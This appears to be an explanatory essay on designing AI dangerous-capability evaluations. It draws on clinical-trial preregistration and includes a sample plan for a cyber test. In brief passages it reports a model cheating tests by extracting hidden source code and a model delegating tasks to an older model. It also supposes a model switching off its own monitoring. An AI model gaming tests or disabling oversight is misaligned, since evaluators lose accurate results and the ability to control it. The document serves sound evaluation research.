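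Gringras and Salahshoor obtained the full text of about a quarter of the papers. Only 21.2% of those that tested a model capable of extended reasoning disclosed whether it was switched on, and 5.6% of those that tested a model capable of using tools disclosed whether it had access to any. Readers of the other papers can't tell whether a failure came from the model or from the setting. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general.

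The researchers did not rerun any of the tests, so they can't say how many of the reported failures would disappear with a better model. They also expected papers with negative conclusions to use weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no clear evidence of this. The study is a reason not to treat an old failure as a current limit, but it gives no reason to think that other researchers choose weak models to make AI look bad.

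### One more technique

Testers can never prove that they have found the most a model can do, because they could always try another prompt or add another tool. This is a good objection to any report that claims to have found a model's maximum ability. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a particular attacker probably couldn't do something, because that attacker also has limited time and ideas.

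Testers can make such a claim checkable by stating their effort. The bare statement that the model cannot complete the attack is hard to assess. If testers add, for example, that three security specialists spent six weeks, fine-tuned the model, allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and failed, readers can compare the testers with the attackers they fear. The Network also asks testers to record the settings they tried and discarded, so readers can see whether the six weeks went into 40 different approaches or one.

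A safety margin can cover some of the remaining gap. To illustrate how small budgets can understate a model's ability, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million. AISI has found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, 5.4 in this example. If testers allow ten million tokens and an attacker could use 160 million, the attacker's budget is four doublings larger, which adds about 22 points. A developer whose limit is 50% should then act when the test score reaches 28%.

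This margin will be too wide if the gains slow down, which is the safer mistake. It may be too narrow if someone invents a better scaffold, which can't be predicted from token budgets. But a very wide margin would restrict models that pose little danger.

Testers also need a rule for when to stop. AISI and Irregular suggest tracking the *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It usually falls as the budget per attempt grows, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that won't succeed. The lowest point is a sensible guide to how long each attempt should run, but it can't be calculated when no attempt has succeeded, which is when testers most need to know whether to continue.

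AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model still solves harder tasks as the budget rises. This check works best alongside a positive control, because a broken tool also keeps scores flat at larger budgets. AISI has released software called optstop that ends a test once its estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves money, but a weak test setup can produce a precise score that is far too low.

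Under Kaur's method, the number of failed campaigns needed before release depends on how bad each wrong decision would be. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a model is dangerous and considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. It should release the model only if the odds of danger are at most 1 to 100. With the best procedure in the table, two failed campaigns reduce the odds to 1 to 81 and three reduce them to 1 to 729, so the developer needs three. With the procedure that finds only 20% of capable models, it would need 27, and improving the procedure would probably take less effort.

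Even a well-justified decision to stop testing may not hold as circumstances change. In 2024, AISI advised testing again when a developer adds tools or allows longer inputs, or when outsiders discover new ways to draw out a model's abilities. A new snapshot of the model can be just as good a reason to retest. In AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a later snapshot was the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

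## How clinical trials fix their main result in advance

A trial of a heart drug can measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and cholesterol, each after one month, six months or three years. Even if the drug does nothing, some of these results may favour it by chance, and a company that chooses its main result afterwards can choose one of those. Medical journals and lawmakers have tried for more than twenty years to make researchers choose the main result in advance.

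### Registering a trial before the first patient

Preregistration means recording a study's plan, with a date, before collecting data. Medical researchers do this in public registries. According to *History, Policies, and Laws*, a timeline from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, Congress passed a registration law in 1997 and the site opened in 2000. But in practice registration stayed largely voluntary, so a company could still run several trials and mention only the one that went well.

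In September 2004, the editors of 11 medical journals announced that they would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it by the time they enrolled the first patient. Their joint statement, *Clinical Trial Registration* from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), applied the rule to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 and gave trials already under way until 13 September 2005 to register.

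In *Update on Trials Registration*, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) list 20 required fields for a trial's registry entry, including the treatment, the target number of participants, and the main outcome with its date of measurement, such as "blood pressure at 12 months". They also complain that some drug companies had filled in entries badly, writing "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name.

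Since 27 September 2007, US law has required most drug and medical device trials with a US connection to be registered, except the earliest safety trials. *FDAAA 801 and the Final Rule*, the registry's guide to the law, gives a deadline of 21 days after the first participant enrols, which is later than the journals allow. The law goes further than the journals by generally requiring whoever is responsible for the trial to post results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, whether or not a journal publishes them. A company still seeking approval can delay for up to two more years. A regulation in force since 18 January 2017 extended the duty to post results to unapproved products and required researchers to submit the full protocol and statistical analysis plan. The government can fine offenders and withhold research grants.

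### Saying exactly what the result will be

The *primary outcome* is the one result that researchers name in advance as a trial's main test. "Blood pressure" is too vague, because researchers could still choose among several dates and calculations. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) covers trial protocols, and *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers published reports. Under both guidelines, researchers state what they measure, which figure they take from each participant, how they combine those figures, and when they measure. A full definition might be systolic blood pressure, change since the start of the trial, averaged over each group, at 12 months.

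A *statistical analysis plan* fixes which participants to include in the calculation, how to treat missing measurements, which test to use and which factors to adjust for. Statisticians normally finish it before they learn who received which treatment, because any of these choices could otherwise bias the result.

Researchers can fix their main result in advance and still disagree about what it means. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in people who keep taking it, but 30% of patients stop because it makes them dizzy, and then get no benefit. The average reduction among everyone given the drug is 7 points. If everyone had kept taking it and responded equally well, the average would have been 10. A health service deciding what to prescribe needs the 7-point figure, while a chemist who wants to know whether the compound works may prefer the 10-point figure.

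An *estimand* is an exact statement of the quantity a study is meant to estimate. The International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, added the idea to its statistical guideline in a 2019 addendum, E9(R1). An estimand specifies the treatment, the patients, the outcome and the summary figure. It also specifies how the analysis will handle *intercurrent events*, which happen after treatment starts and affect the outcome or its meaning, such as quitting the drug or switching to another.

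Intercurrent events also occur in AI evaluations. For example, Claude Fable 5 handed some of its tasks to an older model midway. Defining an estimand beforehand would have settled whether the older model's work counted.

### Several outcomes and early looks

A result's *p-value* is the chance that a useless treatment would produce a result at least as extreme. By convention, medical researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. Each extra outcome they test gives a useless treatment another chance to produce a significant result, and so does checking the same outcome repeatedly as results come in.

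| Number of tests | False positive somewhere, separate outcomes | False positive somewhere, repeated looks at one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |

The middle column assumes the outcomes are independent, so the true figures are lower for related outcomes such as blood pressure and stroke. Repeated looks raise the chance of a false positive less because each look includes all the data from the previous one.

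The simplest correction for several outcomes, the Bonferroni method, divides the 5% significance threshold among them. With ten outcomes, each needs a p-value below 0.5%. The chance of any false positive falls back to just under 5%, but real effects become easier to miss. Researchers can protect their most important outcome from this by ranking the outcomes in advance. They test the first at the full 5% and continue down the list until one fails.

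Trials still need looks at the data before they end, because it would be wrong to keep patients on a placebo after the drug has clearly worked, or on a drug that is killing them. An independent committee usually examines these interim results, and the people running the trial don't see them. One common rule, devised by O'Brien and Fleming, requires much stronger evidence to stop a trial at early looks than at later ones. With five evenly spaced looks, the trial stops at the first only if the p-value is below about 0.000005. The limit rises to about 0.0085 at the third look and 0.041 at the last. Together, the five limits keep the total risk of a false positive at 5%.

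Stopping a trial early for benefit tends to exaggerate the benefit, which is another form of the winner's curse. Under the 2025 guidelines, researchers explain in the protocol any planned interim analyses, who will see the results and who can stop the trial, then describe the analyses and stopping rules in the final report. A team that reruns an alarming AI test until the score drops is also checking results repeatedly, but without a stopping rule.

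### Heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known evidence that these rules matter comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%).

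All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one, so about half of the later trials might have looked successful if researchers could have chosen the main outcome after seeing the results.

Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't show that registration caused the drop, because other changes around 2000 could also explain it. Ordinary heart care had improved, for instance, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials.

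Their list of trials also suggests some caution. About half of the earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, compared with four of the later ones. Such measures are often easier to change than the number of deaths. But this difference can't fully explain why fewer later trials found a benefit. Among trials that counted deaths or events such as heart attacks and strokes, roughly 7 of 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

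The timing of registration is a bigger problem. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether trials had registered before publication, which is a weaker test than checking whether they had registered before enrolment. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of them had probably enrolled patients before they could register. Some may still have fixed their outcomes early in private protocols. The drop is real and large, but it is poor evidence for the effect of registering before the first patient enrols.

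### Outcomes that changed without notice

A registered outcome protects readers only if someone compares it with the published one. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They checked every outcome against a protocol dated before the trial began or, if there wasn't one, against the registry entry. They counted a changed outcome as correct if the trial's authors had declared the change.

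The published papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, more than five per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a correction, though a single missing secondary outcome was enough to require one. Thirteen trials left out a planned primary outcome altogether, which is still a lot for the most prestigious journals in medicine.

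Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. In a dispute over a hepatitis C trial, the *New England Journal*'s editors insisted that the paper did contain a "week 4" result that Goldacre and colleagues had called missing. In the plan, "week 4" was the fourth week after treatment ended, but the paper gave the result for the fourth week of treatment.

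The study had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so it can't show whether registration reduces switching. Goldacre and colleagues also didn't test whether the switches made treatments look better. They cite an earlier review that included eight studies of this question, in which switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

### Accepting a paper before the results exist

Journals can remove much of the temptation to switch by deciding earlier whether to publish. In a *Registered Report*, reviewers assess the researchers' question, methods and analysis plan before any data exist. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and over 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists.

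In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology with the first in each of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Part of that gap must come from unpublished studies, since an ordinary paper with a disappointing result may never be published. The comparison can't separate this from the effect of researchers adjusting their analyses until they get the result they want. The two groups also studied different things. Scheel and colleagues found the ordinary papers by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis", without matching them by topic, and researchers may favour Registered Reports for claims they already doubt.

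*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) made a closer comparison by pairing 193 preregistered psychology studies with similar studies from the same year that weren't preregistered. It left out Registered Reports because peer review changes those plans too. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results. But they had larger samples, which pick up more real effects and could therefore hide a fall in false positives. The paper also counted one result per planned hypothesis from the preregistered studies but all the relevant results from the others. Even so, this is the best evidence here that a dated plan may achieve little when nobody checks it.

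Parapsychology is a useful check because most scientists think its effects don't exist. If they are right, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. One parapsychology journal tried a similar policy decades before *Cortex*. *Registered reports*, an analysis of that journal, found that 28.4% of tests were significant in ordinary papers and 8.4% in papers whose plans came first. Authors chose which kind of paper to write, so this isn't an experiment either. But 8.4% is close to the chance rate, and 28.4% is hard to explain without some selection.

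### Vague plans, unchecked changes and poor theories

Critics point out that plans are often too vague to restrict researchers. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period. Required fields and the fuller definition of an outcome in the 2025 guidelines help. Even a vague plan, if it is public, lets readers see how much room the researchers left themselves.

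Unchecked changes are a more serious problem. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours per trial to compare the plan with the paper, and few readers will do that. The duty to post results also does not appear to be working well yet. In April 2026 the US drug regulator, the FDA, reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of this duty. *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that 29.6% of the relevant studies had passed the deadline without posting any results. The threat of penalties has some force, and *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the latest letters went to two companies in October.

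Registered Reports deal with this better, since authors can make only minor changes, and only with an editor's approval. Ordinary journals could also check with less effort than outsiders, by sending apparent discrepancies back to the authors. Without dated plans, Goldacre and colleagues could not have found any discrepancies.

Reporting guidelines allow researchers to change a planned outcome as long as they say so and explain why. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* think the critics make too much of the plan. They wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", because researchers learn things during a trial and a planned outcome can turn out to be a bad one. They have a point, but the guidelines already allow for this.

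A plan also doesn't improve a poor theory. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, notes that people have called for better theories in psychology for decades. Someone can preregister a foolish hypothesis, test it exactly as promised and learn very little. Reviewers of a Registered Report may catch the problem in time, but Chambers and Tzavella (2021), who support the format, accept that it is not a universal solution. Likewise, preregistering the pass mark for a virology quiz won't make the quiz a better guide to whether an AI model can help someone make a virus.

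### Reporting harms that nobody predicted

A company running a trial has to name in advance the benefit it expects, but it has to report side effects even if nobody expected them. For example, it has to report a patient's liver failure even if the plan mentioned only headaches. Under the 2025 guidelines, researchers explain how they looked for harms and report all the harms they found in each group.

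Some of the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list show why this matters. SANDS, one of the two later trials with a benefit, found thinner artery walls in people who received more intensive treatment. But those people also had significantly more adverse events, and the researchers doubted that the treatment would help in the long run. The ACCORD diabetes trial found no significant difference in its primary outcome, but significantly more people died in the treatment group. An earlier trial of the diet drugs fenfluramine and phentermine succeeded on its main outcome, weight loss, but fenfluramine's makers withdrew it in 1997 after doctors linked it to damaged heart valves.

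It makes sense to treat benefits and harms differently because the errors have different consequences. Correcting for many outcomes makes it harder to claim a benefit that isn't there, but also easier to overlook a real harm. Leaving out the correction for harms leads to false alarms. If a trial compares 100 kinds of side effect and the drug causes none of them, about five will still differ significantly between the groups. Doctors therefore treat an unexpected harm as a reason to look further, for example by checking whether it is more common at higher doses or appears in other trials.

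In an AI danger test, the claim that the model is safe is like the claim that a drug works, so the developer should specify it in advance. Signs of danger are like side effects. If a model tries to switch off its own monitoring during a hacking test, the developer should report it even if the plan didn't mention that behavior.

### When careless work helps the sponsor

In most trials, a company wants to show that its drug is better than something else. If patients forget their pills or nurses record the wrong numbers, the two groups look more alike and the drug's advantage is harder to show, so the company has good reason to run the trial well.

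A *non-inferiority trial*, by contrast, aims to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. Researchers use this design when the new treatment is cheaper or easier to take, or when it would be wrong to give anyone a placebo. Anything that makes the groups' results look alike therefore helps the company.

Suppose an old antibiotic cures 80% of bacterial infections within a week and a new one cures 65%. The company wants to show that the new drug is at most 10 points worse. It is 15 points worse, so it should fail. But the doctors are careless, and two-thirds of the patients they enrol have a virus instead. Neither drug affects the virus, and half of these patients recover within the week. Overall, 60% of patients recover on the old drug and 55% on the new one. With 1,000 patients in each group, the 95% interval for the difference extends to about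 9 points, which is within the 10-point limit, so the inferior drug passes.

Regulators therefore ask whether a trial had *assay sensitivity*, the ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The International Council for Harmonisation set this out in 2000 in its guideline E10, on choosing a control group. A company can show that similar trials have regularly detected the old drug's effect and that it ran this one equally well. It can also test assay sensitivity directly by adding a third group on placebo. In the antibiotic example, this would reveal that the old drug beat the placebo by only 10 points instead of the expected 30. A margin of 10 points would then let through a drug with no effect, so the trial could not establish whether the new drug works.

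Non-inferiority trials tend to succeed. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 very large trials, found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in only 33, but at least 15 of the 17 non-inferiority trials achieved their aim. Researchers choose this design when they expect two treatments to be similar, so the high success rate doesn't mean that those trials were careless.

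A developer trying to show that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one is in much the same position as the antibiotic company. A broken tool or a small token budget keeps both models' scores near zero and makes them look equally harmless. The positive controls described earlier guard against this, as the placebo group does in a trial.

### Where AI tests differ from trials

In both clinical trials and AI tests, one set of data can produce many different headline results, but AI tests are quicker and easier to run. A company could hardly run a 10,000-patient trial in secret and then register it as new, because hospitals, ethics committees and the patients would know. A developer can run an AI test in an afternoon and leave no trace outside its own logs. A dated plan is therefore weaker evidence in AI unless someone can confirm that the developer hadn't already seen the results.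 However, an outsider with access to the model can repeat a suspicious test within days, while a second large trial may take years.

A drug also stays the same throughout a trial, but AI testers keep improving the prompts and tools they give a model, and fixing these too early risks under-elicitation. Medical researchers partly solve a similar problem by looking for the right dose in small trials before they run a large one. Both the journals' rule and US law exempt the earliest trials from registration. The tuning set described earlier serves the same purpose in AI testing. However, attackers keep looking for better methods after the test ends, whereas few diseases change in a comparable way.

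The usual corrections for multiple tests also need care, because they protect against false claims of an effect. If a developer applied one to ten danger tests and required stronger evidence for an alarm on each, real dangers would be easier to miss. A developer who must pass all ten tests before calling a model safe needs no correction, because a model that is dangerous in one respect must still pass the test for that danger, and the other nine tests don't make that easier. A correction is necessary if the developer may call the model safe after passing any one of several tests.

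Publishing a detailed plan in advance is also riskier for AI tests than for clinical trials, because it could leak test questions into a model's training data or give attackers ideas. Drug companies made a milder complaint in 2004, that registration would reveal their research to competitors. The journal editors replied that greater public trust would make up for it. AI evaluators could copy an exception in US law for medical devices that regulators haven't yet approved. The company registers the trial on time, but the registry usually waits until approval to publish the full entry.

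The journals could also pressure researchers, who need to publish. A developer publishes its own system card, so no editor can reject it for lacking a plan.

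## Writing an evaluation plan before the model is tested

AI evaluators could borrow the main idea of clinical trial registration by writing a dated plan before they test a model. The argument for doing so assumes that evaluators choose among settings after seeing results, that their choice can change whether a model looks safe, and that readers can't see the choice. It also assumes that a dated plan would reveal the choice and be practical for evaluators to write.

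### Checking the premises

Elicitation involves changing settings after seeing results. How often evaluators also change which result they report is less clear, and there is little direct evidence from tests for dangerous capabilities. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) offers a hint from ordinary machine learning. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues explained preregistration to six doctoral students, watched them build a model to predict depression in teenagers, and asked what they would do if the final test went badly. Three described going back to the test data in ways that could bias the result if they didn't disclose doing so. The sample is tiny, but these three had just spent about an hour following a plan meant to prevent this.

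METR's pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a real example of the second premise. METR caught the model exploiting flaws in the tests, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, if METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 11.3 hours. If METR counted cheating as success, the estimate went beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so it already had a rule for scoring these attempts before it saw the results.

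In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models are prone to anchoring, which means letting an irrelevant number sway an estimate. Depending on the model, the prompts and the treatment of outliers, a researcher could report strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect. The choice of test settings matters less for a model far from a threshold, since a very weak model will fail a hacking test under almost any prompt.

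Vaccaro also points out that a paper can report one model and one prompt without mentioning the others its authors tried. Some researchers reply that publishing the code is enough, because anyone can rerun an AI experiment cheaply. But rerunning the code reproduces only the final setting. With tests for dangerous capabilities, outsiders often can't even rerun the code, because the tasks are secret and the helpful-only model is private. A log of every run would be much better, but it wouldn't show which run the evaluators had meant to count, and readers would have to trust that it was complete.

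The last premise is the most doubtful. Vaccaro quotes economists who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs "$1 and 30 seconds". She answers that cheap experiments need a plan more, because researchers can more easily try many versions without disclosing them. She is right, but the low cost also makes a plan easier to fake. Her template therefore asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and to confirm that they haven't started collecting data. These requirements won't stop a determined liar, but they make lying riskier because researchers would have to state something specific and false rather than just leave it out.

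The extra work of preregistration seems bearable. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, cite a survey in which researchers associated preregistration with more stress and longer projects but still recommended it. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a preregistered audit of prediction software, logged 147 amendments to its plan and halted four faulty launches. That is a lot of paperwork, but it shows that researchers can change a plan many times and still use it if they record the changes.

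### From conference workshops to PREP-Eval

Machine-learning researchers have tried preregistration. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 that reviewed and accepted papers before the authors ran their experiments, much like Registered Reports. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe the workshops as small, with few submissions.

Hofman and colleagues proposed a lighter approach that uses two short forms. Researchers complete the first before training a model, stating the question, the data and the measure of success. They complete the second after training but before the final test, recording the finished model and anything they have changed. They can experiment freely between the two.

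In *PREP-Eval* (2026), Carro, Burnell and colleagues present a step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations with six phases. They believe it is the first such protocol to include preregistration.

| Phase | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State why they are testing, what they will measure and what resources they have |
| 2. Evaluation design | Choose and justify the tests, and decide how to analyse the results |
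| 3. Project plan | Write a timetable, collect comments and register the plan |
| 4. Data collection | Run pilot tests, record any changes, then run the full test |
| 5. Data analysis | Do the planned analysis and look into anything unexpected |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draw conclusions and file a final report that explains every departure from the plan |

Evaluators register the plan at the end of phase 3 by placing it in an archive that records the date. They can make it public or show it only to a review board or a trusted third party. They may depart from the plan if they explain the departures in the final report. Carro and colleagues note that registering a plan publicly discourages people from registering a test they have already run, because reviewers may ask for changes that can no longer be made.

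The protocol is mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that it may not cover everything a large developer does for a leading model. They also don't explain how to use the results to decide whether to release a model, which is usually the purpose of a danger test. Five of their six worked examples apply the protocol to existing studies, and the sixth is hypothetical, so none shows how well it works during a live evaluation.

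### What institutes mean by preregistration

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice in its July 2026 guide, which defines the term as "documenting, reviewing, iterating, and approving the experiments and draft reports of results" before evaluators start setting up the model. The definition doesn't mention dating, depositing or publishing the plan, so evaluators could meet it without showing the plan to any outsider. The guide also excludes red-teaming, agent evaluations and propensity evaluations, which are among the tests where the choice of attempts and settings matters most.

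*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2024, explains that AISI drafts its report before it receives the model, including the kinds of headline statement it expects to make. The plan also covers the tasks, the scoring, the comparison with people or other models, and the elicitation procedure. AISI gives mostly practical reasons for this. It wants to save work during a short testing period and give senior staff and outside advisers time to object.

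There seems to be no public example of a developer or government institute filing a full plan for a dangerous-capability test before running it. Academics have done so for other kinds of AI experiment. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) registered their plan for *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* on a public site on 25 March 2026, six days before the release of the model they would test it on.

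### When nobody knows the best prompt yet

Testers can't write the best prompt for a model they have never used, so registering a prompt in advance would risk under-elicitation. AISI avoids this by registering its elicitation procedure but not the final prompts and settings. Testers can commit to a search method and a level of effort, such as having two engineers spend five days trying at least ten settings.

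If testers never record their final choice, they can still run the final test, dislike the score and carry on searching. PREP-Eval has the same weakness if evaluators make only its two required deposits, because pilot testing happens between them. Hofman and colleagues' second form prevents this by having testers record the chosen setting, with a date, after the search is over and before they open the final test set.

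Testers can also plan for foreseeable problems. Vaccaro gives the example of a rule to switch to harder questions from a backup set if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. A rule like this lets testers adapt without picking the difficulty they prefer after the fact.

### When a release is only days away

AISI needs one to two weeks for its lightest tests, including checks and reporting, and longer for thorough ones. Carro and colleagues say that their protocol is poorly suited to very short timelines, but AISI adopted preregistration partly because its timelines are short. Both positions make sense, because writing a new plan for every release takes time that evaluators can save by having an approved plan ready.

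The best solution is a standing plan that evaluators apply to each new model and revise only between models. It also makes cheating harder, because nobody can fit a plan to the results of a model that doesn't exist yet. Thomas and colleagues tested this idea for research that uses AI models to label data. They tried 11 settings on successive models and counted how often a setting produced a false finding. In one task, the models judged which of two days of eating had fewer calories. The second day was no lower on average, but 44 results suggested that it was. With the next model, 32 of these false findings (73%) disappeared. In a second task, on spotting AI-written reviews, 74% disappeared.

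In the calorie task, 24% of all usable results gave the false finding, and a setting that had produced it once did so again 27% of the time. Most of the settings that produced it had therefore just been lucky. In the second task, the figures were 12% and 26%, so some settings did carry their bias over to the next model. A standing plan should remove most lucky results but may preserve a setting that consistently makes models look safe.

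An outside evaluator can easily write a plan before getting access to a model. A developer works with snapshots throughout training, so it needs to register its plan before testing the first one. A plan reused for successive models becomes outdated as attackers find better methods and models solve most of the tasks. When evaluators revise it, they can run both the old and new versions on the next model to show readers how much of any change in the score came from the revision.

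### Plans that are dangerous to publish

Evaluators can keep hazardous details and test questions out of public view by depositing the full plan privately and publishing only the threshold, the scoring rule and the number of attempts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, gives full credit to a plan shared with a credible third party.

A developer could also keep the plan private and publish its *hash*, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single word. The hash later proves that the plan existed when the hash was published, but not that it was the only plan. A developer could publish the hashes of 20 different plans and reveal whichever suited the results. A third party that holds the plans can prevent this by announcing how many it has received for each test.

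The third party should also compare the final report with the plan, since few readers could. Government institutes are obvious candidates. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) already recommends that companies give them full methods and results when publication would be unsafe. But an institute that tests the same models may have its own reasons to stay on good terms with developers, so it isn't fully independent.

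### Plans that allow anything

A plan to "test cyber capability using appropriate prompts" would let evaluators report any score in the earlier table of thirty runs. People write loose plans even when they mean well. In Hofman and colleagues' study, several students needed reminders to commit to a single choice, and one wanted to register two approaches without saying which would count.

Thomas and colleagues recommend describing eligible models precisely enough for a stranger to decide whether a new release qualifies. Evaluators can apply the same standard to the whole plan by giving two outsiders the plan and a set of invented logs. If the two calculate different headline scores, the plan is too vague, and the evaluators can still fix it. This test takes an afternoon and would probably catch most of the kinds of problems that critics have found in clinical trial registries.

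### Testing with and without safeguards

A plan also has to state whether the model's safeguards will be on. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should test both ways and report both results. Testing without safeguards estimates what the model could do for someone who steals it or gets past the safeguards, while testing with them shows how well they work against the attacks the testers tried.

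Bowen and colleagues illustrate this with four models from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons, so they would look equally risky if only knowledge were tested. But GPT-4o complied with about half of 39 dangerous requests, while o1 complied with 10–15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied about as rarely as o1 but scored only 55% on knowledge. A jailbreak of o1 would therefore be more useful to an attacker, which a refusal test alone would not show. Bowen's team couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they had to estimate knowledge using questions that the released models rarely refused.

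One good argument for safety could be enough to release a model. If the model can't help build a weapon even without safeguards, it doesn't matter for this release whether the safeguards work. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should still find out now, because the next model may be more capable. This is a good reason to run the second test, but a poor reason to delay a harmless model that fails it. They also acknowledge that making a helpful-only version creates a risk of theft, which careful security can reduce but not eliminate.

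Developers should decide before testing which result they will use for each decision. Otherwise, a developer whose model gets an alarming score without safeguards can cite the reassuring score it got with safeguards. If a developer plans to let anyone download the model's weights, only the result without safeguards should count, because users can remove the model's refusals.

### A plan for an invented cyber test

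Suppose a developer wants to know whether its next model would help a small criminal group break into ordinary company networks. It has built 90 practice networks, each hiding a string of characters that the model has to find. It uses 30 for tuning and 60 for the final test. Before testing any snapshot of the model, it files this plan with a government institute.

| Part of the plan | What the developer commits to |
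|---|---|
| Attacker | Three professional hackers with $20,000 and two months, who get about five attempts at each company before it blocks them |
| Model version | The snapshot intended for release. If that changes, the final test runs again with the same setting |
| Safeguards | Off for the main result, using a helpful-only version. On for a second result, after two specialists spend five days looking for ways around them |
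| Tools | Command line, debugger and network scanner, with no internet access |
| Elicitation | Two engineers spend five days trying ten settings on the tuning tasks, with five attempts per task. They choose the setting that solves the most tasks at least once, and record it with a date |
| Positive control | The previous model must solve at least 12 of the 30 tuning tasks under the chosen setting, as it has before. If it doesn't, the engineers look for a fault before continuing |
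| Token budget | 50 million per attempt, with compaction |
| Attempts | Ten at each of the 60 final tasks |
| Scoring rule | Pass@5, calculated from the ten attempts and averaged over tasks |
| Refusals | With safeguards off, retry up to three times. If more than 5% of attempts still end in refusal, the test can't clear the model. With safeguards on, a refusal is a failure |
| Crashes | Retry up to three times if the testers' equipment fails. A task that never runs counts as solved until someone repairs it. Running out of tokens is a failure |
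| Cheating | Count it as failure, but publish the score both ways. If the two scores lead to different decisions, close the loophole and repeat the affected tasks |
| Stopping rule | Finish all 600 attempts for each result, whatever the early scores, and add only the repeats listed here |
| Threshold | If the upper end of the 95% interval reaches 50% with safeguards off, release the model only if the upper end is below 20% with them on |
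| Late discoveries | If anyone finds a stronger setting before release, run it once on the final tasks and base the decision on the higher score |

The developer chose pass@5 because hackers know when a break-in has worked. The limit of five attempts is a guess, so the developer will also publish the score for each number of attempts from one to ten.

The plan uses a simple formula for the interval so that outsiders can easily check it. If p is the score as a fraction, the margin on either side is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/60). This margin is slightly too wide when the model solves some tasks only sometimes, which makes the test more cautious. The model has to score about 37% or less for the whole interval to stay below the 50% line. Using more tasks would narrow that 13-point gap.

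If attempts cost about $10 each, as in AISI's cyber tests, carrying out the whole plan costs around $28,500 in tokens, not counting the specialists' attacks on the safeguards. Tuning accounts for just over half of this. The attempts would cost the same without a written plan, so the plan mainly adds the time needed to write it.

The rules on refusals depend on what each result is for. A refusal means that the safeguards worked if the test is run with them on, but in a test meant to run without them, it means that the testers didn't fully remove them, so the score may be too low.

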